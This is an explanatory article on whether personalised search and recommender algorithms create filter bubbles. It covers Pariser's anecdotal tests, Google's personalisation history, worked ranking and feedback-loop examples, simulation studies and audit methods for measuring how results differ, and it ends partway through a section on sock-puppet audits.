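# Personalised Search, Recommendation Algorithms and the Filter Bubble: Do Different Users Get Different Results for the Same Query?

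## What is the filter-bubble claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information that results when an algorithm selects what a user sees. The term comes from Eli Pariser, an American activist and former director of the campaigning group MoveOn.org, who was using it by 2010 and made it widely known in 2011 through a book and a conference talk. Pariser argued that search engines, social networks and news sites had begun to choose material for each person based on their past behaviour. As a result, he argued, people would see fewer views that challenged their own, mostly without noticing, and would lose the shared facts that democratic argument depends on.

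### The Egypt and BP searches

The best-known evidence for the claim is a small test Pariser described in his 2011 talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*. When protests in Egypt were the main news story, he asked "a bunch of friends" to search Google for "Egypt" and send him screenshots. In the two he showed the audience, links about the protests filled his friend Scott's first page of results, while his friend Daniel's first page had none. Pariser did not say in the talk what Daniel got instead, but a May 2011 Democracy Now! interview, *Eli Pariser on "The Filter Bubble"*, introduced the contrast as one between news of the revolution and results about Egyptian vacations.

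*The Filter Bubble*, Pariser's book of the same year, describes an earlier test in which two friends searched for "BP" in the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One friend saw investment information and the other saw news. One first page had links about the spill, while the other had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. Google reported about 180 million results for one friend and 139 million for the other.

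Both tests are anecdotes. They show that two people can type the same word and get quite different first pages, but not how often this happens, because Pariser chose which pages to show. They also can't show why the results differed, because he did not report where his friends were, what devices they used or whether they searched at the same moment. Google said on a help page live in June 2026 that time may be one of the biggest reasons results vary between people, and a gap of a few hours could matter a good deal during a fast-moving news story. Pariser was careful about the cause, saying in an interview excerpted in The Dish's *The Filter Bubble* (2010) that the BP difference was "presumably" due to the women's past searches.

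Pariser described both women in the BP test as educated, white, left-leaning and living in the Northeast, and said the one who got investment results was not a stockbroker. Politics therefore doesn't explain the difference in their results, and their interests don't obviously explain it either. Pariser reasoned that if two such similar people got such different results, the difference between their results and those of an elderly Republican in Texas must be even larger. That inference works only if differences between people caused the differences in results, which is what the test was meant to establish.

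### Search engines, recommender systems and some terms

A search engine keeps an index of web pages. When a person types or speaks some words (the query), the engine scores the indexed pages for how well they answer it and returns the best ones on a results page, as a ranked list of links, boxes and summaries. If two people both type "Egypt" and get different results pages, the difference must come from something other than the query.

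A recommender system, such as the Facebook feed or Amazon's list of suggested books, chooses items for a user who has not entered a query. Without a query, it relies much more on records of behaviour than a search engine does. According to Pariser, Amazon's early version tracked which books people bought and which customers had similar tastes, then suggested to each customer what similar customers had bought.

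Personalisation here means changing results according to one person's own record, such as past searches, clicks or account data. Customisation means changing them according to something many users share, such as location, language or device. If everyone in Leeds who searches for "pizza" gets pizzerias in Leeds, that is customisation, and it doesn't put anyone in a bubble of their own. Pariser did not separate the two. One of his most repeated facts, which he got from a Google engineer, is that Google uses 57 signals to tailor results even for people who have not logged in. His examples in the talk were the type of computer, the browser and the user's location, each of which many thousands of people share. The boundary is still disputed. According to Search Engine Land's *How Google search personalization works*, many people who work in search engine optimisation count adjusting for location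 as personalisation, while Google defines the word more narrowly.

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whether they chose the group or an algorithm put them together. Pariser described the filter bubble as new because each person is alone in it, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it. Viewers of a partisan television channel, by contrast, are part of a shared audience, know roughly what they are watching and chose it themselves. Choosing it is an example of selective exposure, people's tendency to choose information that agrees with them. Selective exposure can happen without an algorithm, so one-sided reading is not in itself evidence of a filter bubble.

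For the same reason, we need to distinguish exposure from engagement. Exposure is what a user is shown, and engagement is what the user then opens, watches or shares. If two people receive identical results pages, but one opens only the left-leaning newspapers and the other only the right-leaning ones, their engagement differs completely even though their exposure is the same. In practice, each can affect the other. Pariser wrote that his conservative friends vanished from his Facebook feed after he had clicked their links less often than those of his progressive friends. If he was right about the cause, his engagement altered his later exposure.

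Polarisation can also be either ideological or affective. Ideological polarisation is growing distance between groups' positions on issues such as taxes or immigration. Affective polarisation is growing dislike of people on the other political side, and it can rise even when positions on issues don't change. A study that measures only one kind therefore can't establish whether the other has changed.

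### Personalised search at Google, 2004 to 2026

Google's first version of personalised search used the interests people declared, not their behaviour. On 29 March 2004, Google (2004) announced a trial on its experimental site, Google Labs, in which users selected their interests from a list and used a slider to set how strongly these affected their results. A music enthusiast who searched for "bass" would get different sites from those shown to someone who had declared an interest in the outdoors.

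Google began inferring users' interests the next year. In April 2005 it launched a service that stored account holders' past searches so that they could look them up again (Google, *My Search History*, 2005). On 28 June it introduced Personalized Search, which used that record to order results (Google, 2005). Google reused the "bass" example, but users no longer had to declare an interest in music, because searching for it frequently was enough. eWeek reported in November 2005 that the feature had left testing and was open to anyone with a Google account. Google then merged it with the personalised homepage for everyone who was signed in (Kamvar and Mayer, *Personally speaking*, 2007). Kamvar and Mayer called the effect "subtle" and said users would notice it over time. When Kamvar, a Miami Dolphins fan, searched for "dolphins", he got his football team, while a marine biologist colleague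 got more about the animals.

On 4 December 2009 Google extended personalisation to people who were not signed in. According to *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results*, by the journalist Danny Sullivan in Search Engine Land, Google recorded each browser's searches and clicks for up to 180 days and gave a higher ranking to sites the user tended to click. Someone who often chose Amazon would see more Amazon listings, including for some queries where Amazon had previously just missed the first page, but not in a search for a plumber. Users could opt out. Sullivan asked Google what share of queries it personalised and what share of links changed on a personalised page, but could not get either figure. Pariser dated the start of "the era of personalization" to this announcement, and the lack of published figures helps to explain why he relied on screenshots.

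Google's later statements have mostly played the effect down. Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), by the senior engineer Amit Singhal, described a "subtle, but important" influence on results and said Google had algorithms that deliberately promoted variety. In September 2018, Google told CNBC that it personalised results very little because testing had shown that personalisation rarely improved them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*. That December, Google answered a critical study by its competitor DuckDuckGo with a series of posts, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2018), which dismissed as a "myth" the idea that personalisation gives people significantly different results for the same query. Sullivan, who had by then become Google's public voice on search, repeated in 2021 that personalised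 changes to ranking were "extremely light" and "fairly rare", as Search Engine Roundtable (2021) reported.

The fullest version of this position is in Gomes and Sullivan (2023), a set of emails and a draft blog post from November 2018 that the US Justice Department published as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google. The draft defines personalised results as those changed by "information unique to an individual". According to the draft, Google uses so little of this information because the query is by far the strongest signal of what a person wants. When personalisation does affect the ranking, everyone still gets the same overall set of results in a slightly different order. For example, someone who has already watched a film's trailer might see the showtimes a little higher on the page.

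Readers may fairly question how far to trust this, because Google was defending itself. Sullivan wrote in the same emails that he hoped the post would mark "a real shift away from all the negatives people tend to think". Google also changed what it counted as personalisation. In September 2018 it counted location and the user's previous search as the personalisation that remained. The draft two months later left location out. By June 2026 Google was listing recent searches under "context", alongside location, language and device, rather than under personalisation. Under the definition used here, recent searches are part of a person's own record, so a page Google labels as not personalised may still reflect what the user typed a minute earlier.

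Google still personalises search results as of mid-2026. It tells users that personalisation sometimes changes the order of results or moves a block of videos above the web links, and a "Try without" link at the foot of the page reloads the results without it. Google also offers Personal Intelligence, which uses a person's personal context to tailor search responses. This feature is part of the newer question of whether AI systems give different people different answers.

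### Four claims in one

Pariser's thesis is a chain of four claims. Each can be true or false separately, and each calls for its own kind of test.

1. **The same query returns different results to different people.** In the talk Pariser said that two people searching at the same moment "may get very different search results". Testing this means comparing results pages for identical queries.
2. **The differences follow a person's own behaviour.** What is in the bubble, he said, "depends on who you are, and it depends on what you do". Here a researcher has to hold time, location, language and device constant and vary only the user's history.
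3. **The differences favour what the person already believes.** The book describes search engines as "increasingly biased to share our own views". To check that, someone has to judge which side each result supports and compare it with the user's own position.
4. **The differences change attitudes.** Pariser wrote of filters "indoctrinating us with our own ideas" and pulling people apart. Only a study that measures what people think, and preferably one that also alters what they see, can speak to this.

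Singhal's 2011 post contains an example in which the first two claims hold but the next does not. He wrote that an apple farmer who often visits sites about apple varieties and farming techniques is more likely to get results about the fruit than about Apple computers. If the farmer and a programmer searched for "apple" at the same moment on identical phones, their results would differ because their histories differ. But neither has an opinion about apples for the ranking to favour. The engine has chosen the meaning each of them probably had in mind, which won't change anyone's politics. The same is true of Kamvar's dolphins, the "bass" query and most of the other examples Google published in those years.

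Pariser's political examples were hypothetical. In the book he imagined a green campaigner and an oil executive both searching for "proof of climate change" and getting different pages. This would require the ranking to respond to which side a person is on, and a history of climate searches does not reveal that, since both people probably have one. Personalisation based on favourite sites is a more plausible way to get this result. If Google raises the sites a user clicks most, and the user mostly clicks newspapers of one political leaning, the results will drift that way even if the system never classifies the user's beliefs. Singhal denied that the technology had got that far, writing that Google was not confident enough to say that a user was interested in the New York Times and not the Wall Street Journal. That was one company's account of its own product in 2011, and it does not establish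 what later systems can infer.

The Egypt search fits this scheme awkwardly, because Daniel's results left out the protests entirely rather than agreeing with his opinion of them. Pariser worried about this too, and wrote that important but unpleasant subjects such as homelessness or the prison population might drop out of a personalised world because few people click on them. A person could miss a lot of news about public affairs in this way without being pushed towards either political side. That would be a real loss, but it is a different problem from political division, and evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

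The claims in the chain that most need testing also differ between search and feeds. With a search engine, even the first claim is in doubt, because two people have typed the same words and most people, as Pariser noted, expect the same answer. On a social network, two users have different friends and follow different accounts, so their feeds would differ even if the software showed every post in chronological order. Finding that two feeds differ therefore proves very little. Studies of feeds need to test how much the ranking adds to the differences that people's own choices have already made, whether it favours their existing views, and whether it changes their attitudes.

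## How does personalisation by past behaviour work, and how could it drive users apart?

Search engines and recommender systems personalise in roughly the same steps. They log what people do, condense the log into a profile, gather candidate items, then score and sort them. How far users then move apart depends on how much weight the profile gets and whether what the system shows them feeds back into the log.

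### From a click to a ranked page

The US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google made many details of these steps public. In its ruling on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a Google dataset called Glue as a "super query log". For each query, Glue stores the text, the language, the user's location and type of device, the links and boxes on the results page, and what the user did there, including clicks, hovers and time spent. Google also records how quickly a user comes back from a page, because a quick return suggests that the page was disappointing.

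To personalise results, a system has to condense one person's part of such a log into a profile. Google said in 2011 that it looked for two things in a person's past queries and clicks: "preference", the topics they tend to be interested in, and "pattern", the sites they generally visit for a given topic. A preference for politics would bring someone more political results of every kind, while a pattern could favour one newspaper. The profile can now draw on much more than searches. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists age, gender, home and work addresses, saved and liked items, activity on other Google sites and apps, and data from outside services that the user has linked.

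The next step, retrieval, starts from the query. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, explained it to the judge in October 2023 (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google's index lists the pages that contain each word. For a query of several words, the engine compares the lists and keeps the pages that appear in all of them. The lists are too long to read to the end, so Google puts pages that are likely to be good near the top and stops when it has tens of thousands of candidates.

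Google then scores the pages in stages, because the best methods require too much computation to run on that many. It first uses signals such as how well a page fits the topic, its quality, its location and past clicks to reduce the tens of thousands to several hundred. Machine-learning systems then adjust the remaining pages' scores, though one of them, RankBrain, adjusts only the top 20 or 30. Google sorts the web pages by their final scores, and a separate system called Tangram adds maps, videos and other boxes.

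A recommender system has no search query, so it has to find candidate items in other ways, for example from the accounts a user follows or from items similar to those the user chose before. The user's past behaviour can therefore affect which items are considered, before any are scored.

### How software predicts what someone will like

Almost all large recommender systems use some form of collaborative filtering, according to *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020). This method recommends what people with similar records have liked, as Amazon's early book suggestions did. It needs no description of the items, so it can separate left-leaning from right-leaning readers without any information about politics, as long as people who read one left-leaning outlet tend to read others.

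Comparing people directly works badly when they have few items in common, so many systems give every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict how much a user will like an item, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Suppose a user's vector is (0.9, 0.2). An item with the vector (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while an item with the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the system recommends the first item. The numbers start out random, and during training the system adjusts them until the items people chose score higher than the items they didn't. Engineers don't decide what each number stands for, but one number may end up tracking political leaning if people's clicks divide along those lines.

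A search engine can use vectors without a user profile. RankEmbed, one of Google's deep-learning systems, turns the query and the page into vectors and compares them, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes that became a trial exhibit. Such a comparison gives the same result whoever typed the query, so a search engine can rely heavily on machine learning without personalising anything.

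### Clicks from everyone and clicks from one person

"Google uses clicks to rank results" can mean two things. Google can use everyone's clicks to improve the ranking for everyone, or use one person's clicks to change that person's results. Only the second is personalisation as defined here.

Navboost, one of Google's older ranking systems, uses everyone's clicks. The same notes describe it as a measure of how often users click on a given page for a given query. It covers the most recent 13 months of data; before 2017 it covered 18. The US District Court for the District of Columbia cited Nayak's explanation that the data come from "all users" worldwide. If most people who search for train times choose the same timetable, Navboost ranks that timetable higher for the next person, even if that person has never used Google before.

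Google divides the Navboost data by location and type of device. An internal newsletter from 2014, which a government lawyer read out at the US District Court for the District of Columbia, illustrates why with the query "Norton Pub". Desktop users meant the publisher Norton, while phone users wanted a pub. The result that phone users clicked most was about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was little help to people elsewhere. This division is customisation, since Navboost treats two neighbours with the same type of phone identically.

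Google's help pages describe how it uses a person's past activity. If someone often searches for "tennis", Google gives priority to results related to tennis. Google's *How Search works with your activity* gives the example of a user who searches for "chocolate cake" and then for "how to make", which Google may predict means "how to make chocolate frosting". On another help page, Google says that it reorders results for an individual only when this is likely to be more helpful, and that the effect is sometimes too small to change the order.

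The court was deciding how much of an advantage Google's data gave it over its competitors, and its account of Navboost doesn't measure personalisation. The 13 months of stored clicks therefore aren't evidence that Google creates a filter bubble or that it makes little use of individual histories.

Ranking by pooled clicks can also reinforce itself. According to the notes of the call with Nayak, an early Google signal compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it, but the link's position biased this signal. For "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, and relying on the signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer changed the calculation to allow for position. Without a correction, this kind of loop would push all users towards the same link, whereas a loop based on each person's own clicks could push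 users towards different links.

### How much weight does the profile get?

Suppose a search engine scores each page with the formula

score = relevance + *w* × affinity

Relevance is how well the page answers the query, which is the same for everyone. Affinity is how strongly the user's profile points to that source, and *w* is the weight the engine gives to the profile. Real systems combine many more signals, but a weighted sum is a fair simplification. According to the notes of the call with Nayak, Google's main signals are weighted sums of the logarithms of simpler ones.

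Three sources match a query about a political issue. The left-leaning outlet A has a relevance of 0.80, the right-leaning outlet B has 0.78 and the encyclopaedia C has 0.90. A left-leaning user has an affinity of 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, while a right-leaning user has 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. Both users have an affinity of 0.3 for C.

| Weight and user | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
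|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.05, left-leaning | 0.830 | 0.785 | 0.915 | C, A, B |
| *w* = 0.05, right-leaning | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.915 | C, B, A |
| *w* = 0.5, left-leaning | 1.10 | 0.83 | 1.05 | A, C, B |
| *w* = 0.5, right-leaning | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.05 | B, C, A |

With the small weight, both users get the encyclopaedia first, and only the order of the two outlets below it differs. With the large weight, each user gets their own side's outlet first and the other side's last. The users, their profiles and the pages are the same in both cases, so the weight alone determines how much their results differ.

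The order changes in steps as *w* rises. B overtakes A for the right-leaning user once *w* passes 0.04. After that, neither user's order changes until *w* reaches about 0.33, when A overtakes C for the left-leaning user. At 0.4, B overtakes C for the right-leaning user. An engine can therefore personalise every score on a page and still show everyone the same first result. An outsider who sees only the order can't tell whether the profile had no weight or too little to change anything.

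Google says that its personalisation is light and rare, which implies that its *w* is small for most queries. Auditors can test that claim from the outside by comparing the pages that different users receive.

### How the loop works

So far the affinities have been fixed, but in practice they change with each click. For the left-leaning user with *w* at 0.3, the encyclopaedia scores 0.99 and outlet A scores 0.98, so the encyclopaedia comes first. If the user clicks on A a few times, the affinities might shift to 0.7 for A, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for B. A then scores 1.01 and the encyclopaedia 0.975, so A moves to the top. People click the top result more than the ones below it, so A is likely to get still more clicks and extend its lead.

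The effect is stronger when the system can show only one item, because users can't click on something they don't see. For example, a reader might open 55 of every 100 articles they see from outlet A and 45 of every 100 from outlet B. After showing 100 articles from each outlet, the system has counted 55 clicks for A and 45 for B. From then on, it shows one article a day, always from the outlet with more clicks.

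Because of a slight preference for A, the reader sees only A over the next 1,000 days and opens about 550 of its articles. The count is now 605 to 45, and A's share of the clicks has risen from 55% to 93%. Anyone looking at the profile would conclude that this person has almost no interest in B, but the reader's taste has not changed.

Now suppose the system explores by tossing a coin to choose the outlet on one day in five and showing the leader on the other four. Over 1,000 days, A appears about 900 times and gets 495 new clicks, while B appears 100 times and gets 45. The count is now 550 to 90, so A's share is 86%, which greatly exaggerates the preference. But if the system divides each outlet's new clicks by the number of times it showed that outlet, it gets 55% for A and 45% for B, which matches the actual preference.

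Exploring also lets the system detect when the reader becomes much keener on B, because it still shows occasional articles from B. A system that never explores would keep showing A. But the reader's exposure is still unbalanced, with A filling nine days in ten. To bring it closer to the reader's actual taste, the designers would have to change the rule for choosing what to show, as well as the estimate the rule uses.

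### What formal models and simulations have found

Researchers have studied such loops mostly with mathematics and simulated users, because platforms rarely share the data needed to follow real people for long. The results depend heavily on whether the researchers assume that people's tastes change.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed that they do. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, gave a single user a level of interest in each item, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and let that level change each time the item appeared. They called the process degenerate if interest could move arbitrarily far from where it started. In their simplest version, the next level of interest is

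(1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

where *k* sets how strongly the user's present interest feeds on itself and *b* is a constant push. If *k* is above zero, interest grows exponentially, unless it happens to start exactly at the balance point. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a stable level however often the item appears. With *b* at zero and a starting interest of 1, a *k* of 0.1 takes interest to about 117 after 50 showings, while a *k* of −0.1 takes it almost to zero, as if the user had grown tired of the item. Whether the loop runs away therefore depends on how people react to repetition, and the model can't supply that fact. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that interest is hidden and that any real test would need a good stand-in for it.

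They also proved a more general result for users whose reactions are partly random. The result assumes there is some level above which interest always has a chance of rising further, and below which it always has a chance of falling further. If the item keeps appearing forever, interest will eventually pass any limit. This condition is weak enough that someone whose interest nearly always drifts back to the middle could meet it, though reaching an extreme might take longer than a lifetime. The theorem guarantees that interest will go to an extreme and stay there only if each step is also limited in size and, at high or low levels, interest moves outwards on average by at least some fixed amount.

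Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user who received five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 rounds. Each click or missed click slightly changed the user's interest in that item. Four of the five systems quickly narrowed to five items, including one with perfect information about the user's current interests and two that balanced showing favourites against trying other items. Only the system that chose at random avoided this, but the user's interests still drifted towards extremes, though much more slowly. Since the simulation let clicks reinforce interest without limit, the drift itself was largely an assumption. The useful finding is that the system with perfect information about current interests drove the user to extremes faster than the two that explored.

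Exploration did not always help. Adding a little random noise to the system with perfect information made matters worse, because the system found, by chance, items whose appeal grew even faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process. The best protection was to combine continuous exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no single item had to appear endlessly. Publishing new articles every day may not be enough to protect a news site's readers, because the "items" in the model can also be categories. If a reader is attached to a newspaper or a point of view, another article from the same source doesn't count as a new item.

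Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, assumed instead that tastes stay fixed. They simulated communities of 100 users who each chose one item per round, with ten new items arriving every round. Users knew fairly well what they liked, but an item's place in the list also affected their choices. Under the researchers' formula, an item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the one in first place to be chosen. Some systems trained once on the users' choices, while others retrained every round on choices that their own earlier recommendations had influenced.

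Recommendations made users' behaviour more alike, and repeated retraining strengthened this effect. Users came to behave more like the whole population and more like the people with the most similar tastes, without a corresponding benefit from the items they chose. Behaviour tended to become most uniform among users who were already getting less out of the system. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such simulations, the loop of recommendation and retraining made behaviour more uniform than it would have been if everyone had received the items that best matched their real tastes.

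This is bad for users, but Pariser feared that people would separate, and in this simulation they converged. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Jiang and colleagues modelled one person and could not measure the distance between people. In their model, two people who started with different interests might well end up with different favourites. Chaney and colleagues compared users, but assumed that people's tastes did not change.

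More recent work has tried to make the simulations more realistic. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user took a recommendation with a certain probability and otherwise chose independently. The recommender systems retrained on these choices at regular intervals.

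When Barlacchi and colleagues compared users at the end of the simulation, those who followed recommendations more often could have more varied consumption, even though demand across all users often became more concentrated on popular items. But when they tracked users over time, holding constant how often they followed recommendations, each person's consumption became less varied under every system and in both datasets. Researchers who compare users at only one point in time could therefore conclude that recommendations broaden people's choices and miss the decline.

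It is less clear how much of that decline the recommender caused. How often users accepted recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was initially, and had little effect on the long-term trend. When simulated users chose independently, 40% of the items they considered came from those they had bought or played most before, so part of the narrowing may come from habits the researchers built into the simulated users. Both datasets cover shopping and music, where a narrower range has no obvious political direction.

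Together, the models show that a feedback loop can narrow what a person sees even when their initial preference is slight. They give much less support to the idea that such loops must push people in opposite directions, and none can show what happens to real people's political views.

### Why a specific query leaves less room than a feed

The scoring formula also explains why the risk differs between search and feeds. Suppose the two users from the earlier example now ask something precise, such as the turnout in a particular election. The encyclopaedia has a table with the answer and scores 0.95 for relevance. The outlets mention it only in passing, so A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.38. Even with the large weight of 0.5, both users get the encyclopaedia first, with a score of 1.10 against 0.70 for the left-leaning user's favourite outlet and 0.68 for the right-leaning user's. The two outlets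 still swap places below it, but neither could take first place unless *w* rose above 1.8.

A feed has no query, so it can't rank items by their relevance to one. It may still favour recent or popular items. But if A, B and C are equally recent and popular, any weight on past behaviour, however small, gives the left-leaning user the order A, C, B and the right-leaning user the order B, C, A. In search, the query already reveals a lot about what the user wants. In 2018, Google gave this as its reason for personalising search so little, according to Search Engine Land.

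A query also lets the user escape the loop. The reader in the earlier example, who saw only outlet A for 1,000 days, could have found B at once by typing its name into a search engine. In a feed, the user has to go and look for B, and someone who doesn't know that B exists, or that the feed has stopped showing it, has little reason to.

A user's profile could have more effect when the query is vague, though. Thousands of pages are about equally relevant to "Egypt" or "BP", the words in Pariser's tests, so even a small adjustment based on the profile could reorder them. A search for "news" is vaguer still, and is close to asking for a feed. Google also offers feeds in its search and news apps, which it says highlight the stories and topics that a user interacts with most. The same account record can therefore have very little effect on a person's search results but a large effect on the stories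 they see before typing anything.

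## How can researchers tell personalisation from ordinary variation in results?

Two people with identical profiles can get different results pages, so a difference between two pages is not in itself evidence of personalisation. Auditors first have to measure how much pages vary between identical profiles. They can then check whether pages for users with different histories vary by more than that.

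### Why identical users get different pages

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) sets out the main causes of this variation. The researchers ran their experiments in 2012 and 2013, and later auditors have borrowed much of their method.

A search engine's index changes constantly as the company adds new pages and updates old ones. Google's results differed from one day to the next by about three changes on average, such as an inserted link or two swapped links. Large search companies also run many data centres, whose copies of the index may not always match. The engine estimates a user's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and adjusts the results to that location. Companies run A/B tests too, in which they alter some users' results to see whether those users click more.

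A search engine's estimate of a user's location can be wrong. When Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines from an Amazon data centre in Virginia, Google gave nine of them results with British web addresses, probably because a database wrongly placed them in the UK. An auditor who assumed that Google had located all 22 in the same place would have mistaken this for heavy personalisation.

Some variation remains even when researchers control for all the causes they can. Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *The Matter of Chance*, ran 200 automated browsers on identical machines in Frankfurt, about a week before the busiest day of the 2020 US presidential primaries. They divided the browsers among six search engines, cleared their histories and cookies after every search, and synchronised the searches. Results for "us elections" still varied between identical browsers on every engine. Yahoo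 was the most consistent. It gave every Chrome browser the same top ten results, but not always in the same order.

The same team also had the browsers search for "coronavirus" that day. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020), in *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, report that most of the variation on Google was below the top ten results. Even the top ten varied on DuckDuckGo, which promises not to personalise results. The researchers suggested that the companies might be experimenting, or giving more sources a chance to appear, but could not establish the cause.

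Results can also vary because of the user's previous search, which Hannák and colleagues call the carry-over effect. They searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The results for the second search included the chain's Boston shop, as expected, but also a page about whether Hawaii had one. The effect can be useful. *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (Hoang et al., 2015) gives the example of someone who searches for "python" and then for "programming language", and is likely to get results about the Python language.

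To find out how long one search affects the next (carry-over), Hannák and colleagues used two browsers. One searched for "test", waited, and then searched for "touring", while the other searched only for "touring". When the wait was shorter than ten minutes, the two "touring" pages shared about seven of their ten results, because the first browser's page included results about the Turing test. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. Other pairs of queries gave similar results. The researchers found carry-over on Google, whether or not the user had signed in, but not on Bing or DuckDuckGo. In later experiments they waited 11 minutes between searches.

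Whether carry-over counts as noise depends on what the auditor wants to know. The Hawaii result is personalisation under the definition used here, even though it fades within minutes. An auditor studying the effect of months of clicks needs to exclude carry-over, which could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a long history. But an audit that leaves 11 minutes between searches can't show how much Google adapts its results during a single sitting.

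### Giving each account a twin

Hannák and colleagues created new accounts that differed in only one respect. To test whether gender affected results, for example, they registered one male account, two female accounts and one account with gender listed as "other". Each day, all four ran the same 120 searches simultaneously. Since the two female accounts were identical, any difference between their results had to be noise, and the researchers used the size of that difference as a baseline. They could conclude that gender mattered only if the male account's results differed from a female account's by more than the two female accounts' results differed from each other.

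The researchers also tried to keep the baseline low. They sent every search to one fixed Google address so that differences between data centres would not affect the results. They searched from neighbouring IP addresses so that Google would place all the accounts in the same area. They used the ordinary search page because the interface that search companies provide for programmers sometimes returns different results.

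The same design can test the effect of past behaviour. In one experiment, Hannák and colleagues gave each of ten accounts a favourite news site. Each account ran 24 news searches a day and clicked on its favourite site whenever it appeared in the top ten results. A control account ran the same searches but clicked on nothing. If Google promoted the sites a person often chose, each favourite site would gradually rise in its account's results compared with the control's.

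Real people don't have twins, so the researchers needed another arrangement for them. They paid 200 Google users $2 each to let a web page run 80 searches in their browsers. For each search, a server ran the same query at the same time from two new accounts with almost no history. The researchers then calculated, for each position on the page:

personalisation = how often the user's result differed from a new account's − how often the two new accounts' results differed from each other

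Suppose a user's third result differs from a new account's in 25 out of 100 searches, while two new accounts' third results differ from each other in 15. Ordinary variation accounts for 15 of the 25 differences, and the other 10 need another explanation.

Differences that remain after subtracting the baseline may not come from the user's history, because the subtraction removes random variation but not customisation by location. Although all the searches reached Google from the researchers' IP address, some users got results for shop branches in their own areas, so Google evidently had other information about where they were.

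A single twin may not be enough either. Urman and colleagues questioned whether noise affects all identical accounts equally. If the twins happen to get unusually similar results, the baseline will be too low and ordinary variation will look like personalisation. More copies make this less likely. *Googling the Big Lie*, a 2024 audit of results about the 2020 US election, used 40 identical browsers for each search engine in each location, which gives 780 pairs to compare instead of one.

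### How to measure the difference between two pages

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of results two pages share divided by the number of distinct results across both pages. If two pages of ten results have nine in common, they contain 11 distinct results, so the index is 9/11, or 0.82. A score of 1 means the pages contain the same results, though possibly in a different order.

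Edit distance does account for order. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. In the original 2013 version of their paper, Hannák and colleagues give the example of one account that gets the results a, b, c and another that gets c, b. The distance is 2, because turning the first list into the second takes one deletion and one swap.

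Neither measure takes account of where on the page a change occurs, although people pay much more attention to the first result than to the tenth. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to deal with this. The formula, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write in a slightly different form, is

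RBO = (1 − *p*) × (*A*₁ + *p* *A*₂ + *p*² *A*₃ + *p*³ *A*₄ + …)

*A*₁ is 1 if the two lists have the same first result and 0 if they don't. *A*₂ is the share of the top two results that the lists have in common, *A*₃ is the share of the top three, and so on. The researcher chooses *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that a reader who has looked at one result will go on to the next (*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*, 2015). If *p* is 0.7, readers look at just over three results on average.

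Suppose two lists are identical except that the first two results are swapped. The first results differ, so *A*₁ is 0. The top two results are the same pair of pages, so *A*₂ and all later terms are 1. With *p* at 0.7, *A*₁ has a weight of 0.3, so the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.70.

If the fourth and fifth results swap places instead, only *A*₄ changes. The lists share three of their top four results, so *A*₄ is 0.75. Its weight is 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 0.103, and the score falls by a quarter of that, to about 0.97.

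The table adds two cases in which a new page replaces one of the results. It assumes that the lists are otherwise identical, including below the tenth result.

| Change between two lists of ten | Jaccard | Edit distance | RBO (*p* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results 1 and 2 swap | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Results 4 and 5 swap | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| A new page replaces result 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.48 |
| A new page replaces result 10 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.997 |

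Edit distance is the same in all four cases, and the Jaccard index shows only whether the pages contain the same results. RBO separates a change that almost everyone would notice from one that few would, but its value depends heavily on *p*. Swapping the top two results always gives a score equal to *p*, so the swap that scores 0.70 here would score 0.95 if *p* were 0.95. Urman and colleagues reported scores for *p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.95. RBO scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same *p*.

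All three measures compare links, not content, so two different links affect the scores equally whether they lead to the same news agency story or to opposite views of an issue.

### Simulated users and real users

Sock puppets, the automated accounts that Hannák and colleagues used to test the effects of gender and history, give researchers the most control. The researcher knows each account's entire history and can change one thing at a time. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) added features in stages. Their first group of automated browsers differed only in location, the second also in language, and the third also in browsing history. They ran the third group alongside browsers with no history so that they would not mistake changes over time for an effect of browsing history.

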